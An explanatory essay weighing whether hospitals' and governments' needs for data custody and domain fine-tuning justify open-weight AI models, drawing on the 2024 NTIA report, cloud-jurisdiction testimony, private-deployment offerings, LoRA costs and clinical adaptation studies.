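# Data sovereignty and domain customization as an argument for open-weight AI models

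## The argument and the 2024 US consultation

Some developers of AI models publish them for anyone to download, while others sell access to models that stay on their own servers. Governments have considered restricting publication because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. One argument against such restrictions is that institutions with sensitive data, such as hospitals, banks and ministries, need AI that they can run on their own machines, adapt to their own work and keep for as long as they want. According to this argument, only published models allow this. In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked the public about the risks and benefits of publishing models.

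A model's weights are the learned numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not its training data and code are public. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and usually sells access through an API (application programming interface), which lets the customer's software send inputs to the developer's servers and receive outputs.

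If a hospital uses a closed model through an API to summarize patient records, it sends a record outside the hospital with every request. It can keep the records on site by downloading an open-weight model and running it on a server there.

The hospital may then find that the model misreads its abbreviations or leaves out what its cardiologists look for. It can fine-tune the model by training it further on a small, chosen set of data, perhaps old records paired with summaries its doctors wrote. The *Background* chapter of NTIA's 2024 report also lists techniques that need no new data, such as quantization, which stores the weights as less precise numbers. Such customization typically takes far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. Some closed models can also be fine-tuned through an API, but the training examples then go to the supplier, as the daily requests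 do.

Data residency refers to where an institution stores and processes its data, while data sovereignty refers to whose law and whose decisions govern it. A French hospital that rents servers in Paris from an American company keeps its records resident in France, but an American court may still be able to order the company to hand them over. Open weights do not guarantee sovereignty either. When NTIA describes users running a model with their own computing resources, it includes capacity bought from a cloud service. The hospital's records would then bypass the model's developer but go to a cloud provider's machines. Only local hosting, on hardware the hospital controls, keeps the records from both companies.

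### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. An institution with sensitive data must keep that data in its own custody.
2. It must be able to adapt the model to its domain.
3. It must be able to keep the model running on its own terms.
4. Closed models cannot provide these things.
5. Therefore the weights of capable models should stay widely available.

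A critic can accept all of the hospital's stated needs and still reject the conclusion. The claim that closed models cannot meet those needs depends on which products are available, and it is easiest to defend if "closed model" means only a public API. Suppliers also sell private deployment, in which a closed model runs in an environment reserved for one customer, sometimes in the customer's building. If such an arrangement meets the hospital's needs, the premise that closed models cannot do so is false for that hospital.

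The step to the conclusion is weaker still, because the hospital needs only a copy of some capable model's weights, while the conclusion is that everyone should be able to download them. NTIA gives the example of a developer who shares weights with vetted researchers but not with the general public, and in principle a developer could treat hospitals the same way. A defender of wide availability therefore has to show that selective access would fail in practice, perhaps because vetting would shut out small clinics or because developers would refuse to offer it.

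Defenders of open-weight models also have to show that the benefit is worth the risk. This is awkward because both arise from the fact that no supplier can take a published model away from its users, whether they are hospitals or criminals.

### The NTIA report

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Section 4.6 directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA, to consult companies, academics and civil society about "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, and to send the President a report with recommendations. Under the order's narrow definition, a dual-use foundation model must have at least tens of billions of parameters (here, weights), work across a wide range of contexts, and perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts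 make biological weapons.

NTIA opened its request for comment in February 2024. It reported 332 written responses in a notice dated April 5 (NTIA, 2024). It also held two public events, and in July it published the resulting report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (NTIA, 2024).

The executive summary of the NTIA report lists among the main benefits of open weights that people can use models "without sharing data with third parties, increasing confidentiality and data protection." The background chapter is more careful. It says that running a model locally avoids sharing data with the model's developers, which can matter for confidentiality in healthcare and finance, but the next sentence adds that local use also makes misuse harder to monitor. A later chapter on competition says that organizations that control their own models have more control over the sensitive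 data they use in fine-tuning, while access through an API may raise concerns about privacy and delay. The agency singles out healthcare and education providers in this discussion.

NTIA makes these claims about healthcare, finance and education without citing a source, counting the institutions that turned down closed models over data concerns, or estimating how many leaks were avoided. Its closest thing to a worked example is from cyber defense: Security-BERT, a threat-detection model that lets firms analyze sensitive data without sending it to an outside supplier. But NTIA acknowledges in an endnote that Security-BERT is too small to count as a dual-use foundation model, so it illustrates a benefit of open weights in general, and only indirectly of the models the President had asked about.

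That gap matters because of the yardstick the agency chose. Most of the debate over open weights uses the idea of marginal risk: the risk that releasing weights adds to what closed models and existing technology already pose. NTIA applied the same idea to benefits and set three conditions. A benefit counts only if it

- differs in size between open and closed versions of such models;
- is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology, including smaller AI models;
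- comes from future releases, over and above what developers have already released.

The agency did not apply this test to the data benefit, and the hospital's case suggests that much of the benefit might not pass. If a closed model installed in the hospital's own building protects the records equally well, open weights provide no marginal benefit. The same is true if a model with eight billion parameters summarizes records well enough, since the agency's own example of a model outside its scope is one with fewer than ten billion. A restriction on future releases would leave the hospital with every open model it already has. It would lose the improvement that the next open model would have brought over whatever else it could run privately. That loss could be large for a demanding clinical task and perhaps small for summaries, but the report does not estimate either.

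In its policy chapter, NTIA weighs three options: restrict the availability of weights, monitor the situation and build the capacity to respond, or accept and promote openness. It warns that restriction could reduce transparency, slow research, and drive investment and talent to more permissive countries. It says promoting openness would reduce burdens on developers and improve access for small businesses and researchers, and it expects the main benefits to come from innovation and research. Neither list includes the benefits for confidential data and local hosting that appear earlier in the report. This omission has some practical importance because one of the interventions NTIA keeps in reserve is to stop the open sharing of weights and allow the public to use only hosted models. NTIA calls this less extreme than a complete ban, but it would be close to one for a hospital that must keep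 its records on site, unless the developer offered a private copy.

NTIA found the evidence insufficient to conclude definitively that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted, or to conclude that they would never be appropriate in the future. It recommended that the government impose no restrictions for the time being, but collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds of risk, and be ready to act. Opponents of restrictions can fairly cite this as a decision in their favor in July 2024, but not as a finding that the needs of hospitals outweigh the risks of release, because the agency never made that comparison.

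### Stability AI and CNAS

Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion image generators, had sent the agency a fuller version of the argument in March 2024. Its *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) argues that a model needs optimizing before it performs a particular task reliably, and that optimizing it takes exactly the data an institution least wants to share. Local deployment keeps those training examples in-house, along with the later prompts, uploaded documents and outputs. This is a better argument than the agency's own because it explains why the problem grows as the work becomes more specialized. A hospital that wants summaries in the style of its own cardiologists may have to assemble thousands of records for training, while one that only wants to polish letters exposes little.

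On control, Stability AI warned that a supplier may update a model without telling its customers, and that the update may make the model worse at their task. If the hospital tests its summarizer in March and the supplier changes the model without notice in May, the test results no longer describe the system that doctors are using. Stability AI also warned that a supplier may change the price, terms or access. The company thought independence would matter most in regulated sectors, including healthcare, finance, labor, public administration and legal services.

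The evidence is thin. Stability AI cites one figure, that over a third of firms call sharing proprietary data a major obstacle to deploying language models. It comes from a 2023 survey by Predibase, which sold tools for fine-tuning and running open models. The figure measures worry among firms in general, not whether the worry was justified or how many of those firms held anything like medical records. Stability AI also attached six testimonials from users, who are architects, designers and the heads of small technology and media firms. Some write about not wanting to depend on a third party, but none speaks for a hospital or a public agency.

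Stability AI also had a disclosed commercial interest because it sells tools and services that help customers adapt and deploy its models. That is not a reason to dismiss its argument, but it may help explain why the company compared local deployment with access through a third party's application or API. It did not consider a closed model running on the customer's premises, so it left the premise about closed models largely untested. Elsewhere in the comment, it conceded that whether a developer publishes weights has little bearing on how reliable the finished application is, a point that defenders of open weights sometimes overlook.

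The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, accepted much of this but drew a more guarded conclusion. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, CNAS researcher Caleb Withers (2024) listed customization and self-hosting among the benefits of open weights. Customers who run a model themselves can potentially reduce the risk that third parties see their inputs and outputs. They also gain some protection against outages and against a supplier retiring the model they rely on. But without documentation of the training data and methods, he wrote, users remain at a disadvantage to the developer, and the largest models are impractical to run or fine-tune on consumer hardware. He also listed two risks of open weights: users can easily strip out safeguards, and a release cannot be reversed.

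The two comments disagree about how far open models trail closed ones, which matters a good deal to the hospital. Stability AI said the gap was narrowing, from about 28 months in the time of GPT-2 to eight or ten months for rivals of GPT-3.5. Withers thought it might widen because of rising training costs, growing secrecy, scarce data and stiffer price competition. His example was the French company Mistral, which released the weights of its earlier flagship models but withheld those of Mistral Large. The example matters more than the forecast, because even where releasing weights is legal, the hospital will have no new models to download if developers decide that publishing them is no longer profitable.

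In a comment quoted in NTIA's endnotes, Hugging Face, which runs the main platform for sharing open models, pointed out that developers had adapted such models to run on single graphics chips and even on ordinary processors. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group also quoted there, noted that Mistral 7B was small enough to run on a laptop or even a phone, which removes the need for a cloud provider. Both points weaken the objection about hardware. They also suggest that modest models can meet some local needs, but they give little support to the claim that the most powerful models must be open.

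Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and his co-authors expected open models to help competition among applications, but not to make the markets for computing and specialized hardware less concentrated. A hospital that no longer depends on a model supplier will still depend on someone for chips. The extracts from Microsoft cover risk assessment and the likelihood that some safeguards will fail, but not custody. The think tank RAND came closest to challenging the final step of the argument. It described structured access, which gives different users different levels of access, as a way to deliver "many of the benefits" of wide release with less risk.

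NTIA cited no hospital in support of its argument about patient data. Its endnotes do quote health organizations, but on other subjects. The Connected Health Initiative wrote about the shortage of care workers and international rules, the AI Healthcare Working Group about assessing marginal risk, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security about the misuse of biological models.

### The claim after 2024

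The Trump administration restated the argument more strongly in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. NTIA had written that local use can be important for confidentiality, while the administration wrote that many businesses and governments have sensitive data that they cannot send to closed-model vendors. It gave this as a reason open models help AI adoption, but offered no figure for how many institutions are in that position. The plan left developers to decide whether to publish weights and called on the government to create a supportive environment for those who do.

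Industry signatories repeated the argument in a letter on July 24, 2026. Like Stability AI in 2024, they had a commercial interest in the issue. So did Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and replied to the letter.

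## Keeping sensitive data in the institution's custody

Suppose a doctor at the hospital asks for a summary of a patient's record, and the hospital uses a closed model through an ordinary API. The hospital's software encrypts the record and an instruction and sends them over the internet to the supplier's server. Encryption protects the record in transit, but the model can only work on readable text, so the server decrypts it. The record is then in the memory of a machine the hospital does not control. The server sends back a summary and may log both the record and the summary.

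How long the log lasts depends on the supplier and the model. Anthropic's API keeps it for seven days by default, according to the hosting company OpenMetal. But on June 9, 2026, Anthropic announced that for its most capable models it would keep every prompt and response for at least 30 days to help it detect new kinds of cyberattack, according to it-daily's *Anthropic Allows Enterprise Customers Own Storage of AI Data* (2026). While the log exists, an employee with the right permissions could read it, an intruder could steal it, and a court could order the supplier to produce it. A hospital that uses the model through a cloud company adds another party. *Data retention*, by Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a setting that lets AWS keep requests and share them with the model's developer. Some models work only with that setting.

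If the hospital runs a downloaded model, the request goes from the records system to a server in the same building. The weights are a file of numbers and cannot send data, but the software that runs them can, for example through usage reports or a web-search tool, so the hospital's staff have to switch those features off. The hospital decides whether to keep a log of requests and when to delete it. Its system administrators can read the log, as can any contractor with access to the server. A court can still demand the log, but it has to serve the order on the hospital, which therefore knows about the order and can contest it.

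### What the law requires

US law generally allows a hospital to send patient records to an outside model. The health privacy law HIPAA lets a hospital share identifiable records with a company that works on its behalf if the company signs a business associate agreement, which limits how it may use the records and requires it to protect them and report breaches. Sending a record through an API under such an agreement can be legal, but pasting it into a consumer chatbot without one would normally break the law. A US hospital that refuses every outside API is therefore usually doing so out of caution, perhaps for good reason, rather than because the law requires it.

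The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter but does not require local hosting either. It allows organizations to process health data only on listed grounds, such as medical care. The hospital stays responsible for the data, and its supplier may act only on the hospital's documented instructions. If the data leaves the EU, the hospital needs a further legal basis, such as a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately, or standard contract clauses. Under the regulation, a foreign court order does not by itself justify handing data over unless it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty.

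That last rule can conflict with American law. The CLOUD Act of March 2018 lets US authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction even when the data is stored abroad, as ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* explains. The act therefore covers data on the servers the French hospital rents in Paris.

On June 10, 2025 (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025), Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's director of public and legal affairs in France, told a French Senate committee of inquiry that he could not guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French data to the US government without French consent. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, he added that this had never happened and that Microsoft checks every request carefully. But the company can refuse only requests that are formally unfounded, and it must get permission from the US authorities before telling the customer about a request.

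In May 2026 a committee of the lower house questioned Microsoft, Google and Amazon together, again under oath (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, pointed out that the CLOUD Act gives no automatic or mass access to data. A judge has to approve each request for content, based on evidence that the data will help prove a specific crime. She said Microsoft had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority, but that there had been one case involving a private company in the past three years. She also noted that a 2023 EU regulation lets authorities in one member state order a cloud provider to produce evidence wherever the data is stored, so American law is not the only law that reaches across borders.

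The committee's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked several times whether the companies would have to hand over data once they had lost every appeal. De Bilbao answered that Microsoft contests requests in court. Amazon's representative called the question hypothetical. Google's representative said his company obeys judges in every country where it operates. Chatelain took Microsoft's and Amazon's answers as a yes, which seems right. The committee's chairman, Philippe Latombe, also raised Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American companies without a warrant for each person. Google's representative said that US rules prevent the company from giving exact figures for such requests, and that it publishes only broad ranges.

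Based on this testimony, an American agency seems very unlikely to read a particular patient's discharge summary. A defense ministry, or a hospital that treats heads of state, may reasonably refuse to accept even that risk. Contracts and server locations cannot remove it as long as the supplier is under US jurisdiction and can read the data. Microsoft and Amazon therefore based much of their case on the second condition, since a company cannot hand over data it has no technical means to read.

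### Between the API and the download

Between an ordinary API and downloaded weights, suppliers offer closed models on increasingly private terms.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can read the data | Who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | The developer or its cloud partner | The supplier, during processing and for as long as it keeps logs | The supplier |
| API with no-retention and regional terms | The developer or its cloud partner | The supplier, during processing | The supplier |
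| Isolated government or customer cloud | The cloud's operator | The operator, unless special hardware prevents it | The operator; the developer can withhold updates |
| Closed weights on the customer's premises | The customer has the machine but may be unable to copy the weights | The customer and any outside firm that runs the system | The customer; the supplier through the license and, if the system stays connected, possibly from a distance |
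| Downloaded open weights, hosted locally | The customer | The customer and anyone it lets in | The customer |

No-retention terms prevent a provider from storing sensitive data, but the provider still processes it. In the strictest setting on Amazon's cloud, AWS writes no request or response to durable storage, shares nothing with the model's developer and blocks any model that requires retention. Anthropic's June 2026 rule required a month's retention for its newest models, so a hospital with that setting could not use them. Customers in finance and healthcare were reluctant to leave sensitive data with a supplier for that long, and Anthropic now plans to let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, in phases from fall 2026. Until then, eligible customers can use the models with no retention for a limited time, for their own internal applications.

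CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* quotes Anthropic as saying the new system gives "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)." That seems too strong to me, because the record still passes in readable form through the servers that run the model, and because nobody outside Anthropic knew, when it-daily reported the plan, how the company's safety monitoring would work inside customers' storage.

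That is a real improvement on leaving the log with Anthropic, but the episode also supports the argument for open weights, because the supplier changed the terms of custody twice within months.

Regional terms also have gaps. OpenAI offers to process requests inside the customer's region in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates, as tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* reports. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* reports that the guarantee in the Emirates covers only one model, GPT-5.2, and that functions such as routing and analytics may still run elsewhere. OpenAI also remains an American company regardless of where it processes requests.

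An isolated cloud can change that if a local company runs it. In France, the defense company Thales controls S3NS, which runs a cloud on Google's technology. Google has an observer's seat at S3NS, with no vote or veto. In December 2025, the French cybersecurity agency approved the service under SecNumCloud, its standard for sensitive data. Google's representative told the Assemblée nationale that Google could not meet this standard itself because it is American. Orange and Capgemini run a similar cloud, Bleu, on Microsoft's technology. In Germany, OpenAI planned a 2026 launch for public bodies on Delos Cloud, which belongs to the software company SAP.

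A leading developer can also go further and place closed weights on a customer's machine, as OpenAI has done for one unusual customer. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado on a classified network, for its own researchers and those of two sister laboratories.

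The Venado deal does not show that a hospital could get the same terms. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, and few customers have a nuclear laboratory's bargaining power. OpenAI also has a partnership with the computer maker Dell, but it describes ways to connect its products with a customer's Dell systems, which is different from moving the model's weights there. Anthropic offers four ways to keep more of a system in-house, but according to OpenMetal, none of them puts the model on the customer's hardware.

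### Gemini on the customer's premises

Google has the most developed product of this kind. In April 2025, Google executive Shirodkar (2025) announced in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* that Gemini models would run on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud for customers' own buildings, with a public preview from the third quarter. He wrote that until then, organizations that had to keep data on site had only open-source models and tools. This concession from a seller of closed models suggests that Stability AI was broadly right about the market in 2024, and that the premise about closed models has weakened since.

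The product comes in two versions. The connected version runs on the customer's hardware while Google manages the software. The air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies and operates without a connection to Google or the internet. Gupta and Haridas state in *Delivering a secure, open, and sovereign digital world* that Google therefore cannot access the air-gapped version from outside or switch off what customers run on it. Google makes no such promise for the connected version. Customers can also choose another company to operate the air-gapped system, but a hospital that does so has to trust that company's staff.

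The US government has authorized the air-gapped version for Secret and Top Secret work. Gupta and Haridas list NATO's communications agency, the German armed forces, the UK Ministry of Defence, Singapore government agencies and the US Air Force among its users. The cloud also runs ordinary software, so these users may not be running Gemini on it. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) gives a clearer example, quoting the head of Samsung SDS on using Gemini locally to analyze factory data. None of these customers is a hospital. The closest example is MGEN, a French health insurer that is building on the S3NS cloud.

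Isolation has practical drawbacks. Someone must first download the software on a connected machine and then carry it to the isolated system, as Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* explains. The price is also hard to find out. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* lists a starting price for the connected version but tells customers to request a quote for the air-gapped one.

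On April 22, 2026, the hosting company Cirrascale (2026) announced that it would offer a smaller package, with Gemini running on Google Distributed Cloud, connected or air-gapped. In VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, described the machine as a single Dell server with eight Nvidia chips, which can be kept in Cirrascale's data center or the customer's. The weights are held only in volatile memory, so they are erased when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the server, it shuts down and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. To get a new version of Gemini, the customer either connects the server to Google briefly over a private line or swaps it for another one.

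Driggers called this "full blown Gemini," but Google's own announcement that day was narrower, at least for the connected version. Sambi wrote that the latest Flash models, Google's faster and cheaper line, were available in preview. A hospital would need to ask which model it was buying and how an air-gapped server gets its model back after a power cut, which Driggers did not explain.

### Confidential computing

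The Cirrascale server relies on confidential computing. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or network, but a computer has to decrypt the data to work on it, and an administrator with enough access can then read it from memory. With confidential computing, the chip encrypts the contents of memory with keys that it does not expose to the operating system or the administrator, and decrypts the data only inside a protected area. The chip can also produce a signed fingerprint of the software it has loaded. The hospital's system checks this fingerprint against the expected one and releases the record only if they match.

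The same method protects both the hospital and Google. NVIDIA says that prompts and fine-tuning data stay encrypted when Gemini runs on its Blackwell chips, which protects the hospital from the operator. Google can put its weights in a building it does not control without letting the hospital copy them, which makes the arrangement in the fourth row of the table commercially possible. The method could also help with compelled disclosure. De Bilbao told the Assemblée nationale that Microsoft cannot supply data when it uses confidential computing and the customer holds the keys.

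The hospital still has to trust the chip's maker, whose keys the signature depends on, and whoever wrote the software, since a correct fingerprint proves which program is running, not that it is harmless. Researchers have also broken earlier designs through physical attacks and by measuring side effects of a computation, such as its timing. The technique also does not stop a doctor from copying the finished summary into an email. For most hospitals, these risks are probably smaller than those of an ordinary API. An air gap reduces them further, because a software flaw is much less useful to an outsider when the machine cannot send anything out.

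### What local hosting takes

With open weights, the hospital doesn't have to negotiate with the developer, but it still has to pay for the hardware. A weight stored in 4 bits takes up half a byte, so the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 35 GB and fit on one data-center graphics chip. At 16 bits per weight, a common format for published models, they take up 140 GB and need two chips with 80 GB each. The weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 TB even at 4 bits.

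Nvidia's HGX B200, an eight-chip server, has about 1.4 TB of graphics memory. The larger model's weights would fill it, leaving no room for the patient's record or the model's intermediate results. The newer HGX B300 has more than 2 TB and could hold all of these. Sambi names the same servers for running Gemini on premises, and they typically cost several hundred thousand dollars. An open model of this size therefore saves the hospital the license fee but needs the same class of server. A 70-billion-parameter model has a much clearer cost advantage, if it is good enough for the task.

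Many institutions cannot afford the bigger machine. *You cannot download a data centre* (Sadki, 2026), which discusses health ministries in developing countries, concludes that owning the hardware is out of reach for most of those countries, but that controlling the model may still be possible. A ministry that runs downloaded weights on rented servers has to ask the same questions about the cloud company as it would about an API.

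Local hosting also makes the hospital responsible for security. Ollama, a popular program for running open models, has no built-in password check, so a technician who exposes it to the internet by mistake lets any stranger use the model. If the hospital has connected the model to its records, the stranger may be able to read those too. A good security team will prevent this, but a small clinic may have nobody to install updates or read the access logs. For such a clinic, a well-run cloud service under a proper contract could be safer.

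Amazon's Julien Lépine made a similar case to the Assemblée nationale. He said that traditional systems are often less secure than the cloud, and that AWS blocked more than 300 million ransomware attempts in 2025. Amazon profits when customers accept this argument, and a count of blocked attacks does not show how often attackers succeed against either kind of system. His example from Ukraine is stronger. In the hours after Russia invaded in February 2022, AWS helped the government secure more than ten petabytes of data from 42 public authorities. These authorities had depended on isolated data centers that Russia might destroy, so keeping the only copy of their data on their own premises had become riskier than storing it elsewhere.

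## Adapting a model to a specialized domain

Wherever the hospital runs its model, the summaries may still leave out what its cardiologists look for. The cheapest fix is to give the model better instructions. The hospital can put a list of its abbreviations, a template and two or three good summaries at the top of every request. It can also use retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant passages in the hospital's guidelines or the patient's earlier letters and adds them to the request. Neither method changes the weights, so both work with a closed model behind an API. But both make every request longer, slower and more expensive. Some habits of a good cardiologist are also hard to write down as rules.

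A hospital can fine-tune a model on old records paired with doctors' summaries. A training program compares the model's summary of each record with the doctor's and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the difference. Continued pre-training adapts the model more extensively. In pre-training, developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. The hospital can resume that training on millions of its own notes, which need no paired summaries, and then fine-tune the result.

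Training a model requires access to its weights, but the supplier of a closed model can train it for the hospital. The need for adaptation is therefore an argument for open weights only if suppliers refuse, do it badly or attach terms the hospital can't accept.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes far more memory than running it. A common training method stores four numbers for each weight: the weight itself, the correction computed from the latest examples, and two running averages of earlier corrections. At two bytes per number, a model with 70 billion weights needs 560 GB, not counting intermediate results.

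Low-rank adaptation, which the paper *LoRA* (2021) introduced, avoids most of this cost. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the tuned model uses

W' = W + BA

Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which makes 67,108,864 numbers. At rank 16, B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Each contains 131,072 numbers, so the hospital trains 262,144 in all, or 1 for every 256 in W. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix of the same size as W, so the two can be added. The correction is less flexible than full fine-tuning because A condenses the 8,192 numbers entering the layer to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 8,192. The correction can therefore react to only 16 combinations of the inputs. In the original tests on four language models, including GPT-3, the method worked as well as full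 fine-tuning or better.

If the hospital trains one number for every 256 parameters in a 70-billion-parameter model, it trains about 273 million numbers. Those take a little over 2 GB of memory during training, on top of 140 GB for the frozen weights. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Oermann and Chen, 2025) describes using this method, LoRA, on a model of that size at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system. The researchers used one server with eight 80 GB chips and chose LoRA because full fine-tuning would not fit. At the cloud prices they quote for another training run, just under $4 per chip-hour, a day on such a server costs about $750.

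The finished correction is a file of about half a gigabyte, so the hospital can keep one for cardiology summaries and another for billing codes, and use both with the same base model. Preparing the examples may cost more than the computing. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. A cardiology department could probably produce that many, but doctors would have to check each one.

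### What closed suppliers offer

LoRA also suits suppliers of closed models, who can keep one base model and a small correction for each customer. OpenAI is nevertheless phasing out fine-tuning for customers. In May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one, and from January 6, 2027, even active customers will be unable to start new jobs on its self-serve platform. Existing tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models, which it will do on January 14, 2027, for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

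By May, GPT-4.1 and its smaller variants were the only OpenAI models still open to ordinary fine-tuning on examples, according to a customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*. A hospital that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the last possible day would have little more than a week to use the customized model. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity through its sales team after a shutdown.

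Google still offers fine-tuning. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list the service as generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash from November 20, 2026, though that month's entries for the newer Gemini 4 models do not list tuning. The customer chooses the number of passes over the data, the size of the correction and how fast the model learns. The tuned model runs in Google's cloud, and Google gives the customer its address.

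That model is available for only a limited time. In *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, Google Cloud commits to supporting one tunable model only until May 2027, a year after the model's release. In the forum post *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer with a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in production asked how to plan for its shutdown in June 2026, since Google did not yet allow fine-tuning of any Gemini 3 model.

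Closed models can also allow deep adaptation, and Amazon goes furthest. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* describes a service that lets customers start from early checkpoints (copies of a closed Nova model saved partway through its training) and mix their own data with Amazon's at each stage. This can give the hospital more than downloading a typical open-weight model would, because most developers of such models publish only the finished weights, without the training data.

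But WorkOS, a software company, reports that Amazon does not give customers the raw weights and that Forge models are not portable. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker training jobs*, Amazon stores the tuned model from an ordinary Nova training job in a location it manages and encrypts it with keys it manages. The customer cannot use its own keys there.

Anthropic's models are barely available for fine-tuning. In mid-2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. Customers' control over where the models run has improved faster. Since December 2, 2026, they have been able to run Claude models in their own data centers through AWS AI Factories, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026).

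A hospital that downloads a model's weights can train it with any method, including one published last month, and keep using a tested version for ten years. The fine-tuning services from OpenAI, Google and Amazon offer a fixed set of methods, and the customized model is available only as long as the supplier supports it. These services also run in the supplier's cloud, so the hospital has to send its training records there. The case for open weights is therefore strongest when an institution needs to change a model extensively and cannot let its data leave its own systems.

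An institution with less strict needs can fine-tune open weights on rented machines. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) lists versions of Llama and Qwen, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Amazon then handles the institution's records, but if it drops the service, the institution can download the same base model and repeat the training elsewhere. After January, new customers will find OpenAI's open-weight models the easiest of its models to fine-tune.

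### Where the gains come from

The NYU study gives detailed evidence that adaptation can help a hospital. Jiang and colleagues trained a family of small models, called Lang1, from scratch on 80 billion tokens of NYU Langone's patient notes and 627 billion tokens of internet text. They tested the models on five tasks: predicting 30-day readmission, death in hospital, length of stay and insurance claim denial, and estimating a patient's burden of chronic illness. The test notes were from 2024, and the training notes were written earlier.

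The study scores models by AUROC. For readmission, this measures how often a model predicts a higher risk for a patient who was readmitted than for one who was not, so random guessing scores 50%. Without fine-tuning, the best model scored 94.2% at predicting deaths, but scores on the other four tasks ranged from 36.6% to 71.7%. After fine-tuning, the one-billion-parameter Lang1 model beat the best untuned model on every task, by 1.66 points for deaths and as much as 23.66 points for insurance denials. The untuned models included DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model 671 times the size of this Lang1 model.

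Most of the 23.66-point gap came from fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned two general open-weight models, the 70-billion-parameter model and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, on the same tasks. Lang1 beat these by only 3.64 to 6.75 points. For predicting insurance refusals, fine-tuning a general model therefore closed at least 16.9 of the 23.66 points. For predicting deaths, it didn't help enough to matter, since the best untuned model came closer to Lang1 than either fine-tuned general model did.

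The remaining lead probably comes from the hospital's private data. The small Llama is the fairest comparison because it is about the same size as Lang1 and received the same full fine-tuning, but had not previously trained on NYU's notes. The 70-billion-parameter model received only a small rank-8 LoRA update. The researchers also cut every note to 512 tokens, a few hundred words, for fine-tuning, which may have prevented the larger model from using its ability to handle long records.

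NYU trained Lang1 from scratch, so none of the model's lead comes from access to another developer's weights. A ban on publishing powerful models would not have stopped the project, and a model with one billion parameters is far too small to meet the executive order's definition. Jiang and colleagues estimate that 30 days of computing on 64 chips cost about $180,000, which they argue a large health system can afford. But NYU also had notes on 11.7 million patients and its own computing team. A smaller hospital would have to start from a general model, so it would need either published weights or a supplier's tuning service.

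The study does not settle whether open or closed models are better at this work. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o only without fine-tuning, although OpenAI sold fine-tuning for it at the time. They also had no access to the probabilities behind GPT-4o's answers, so for most tasks they estimated them by asking each question ten times, and they limited those tests to 1,000 examples to save money. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are now old, and a current model might need less tuning.

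*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, 2024) compared ten medical language models with the general models they were built from and found much less benefit from medical training. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical version was better in 26.7% of cases, tied in 16.7% and significantly worse in 56.7%. A companion paper, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), offers one reason that earlier results looked better. If researchers test both models with a single prompt and don't check for statistical significance, they can mistake the effect of a prompt that happens to suit the medical model for real progress.

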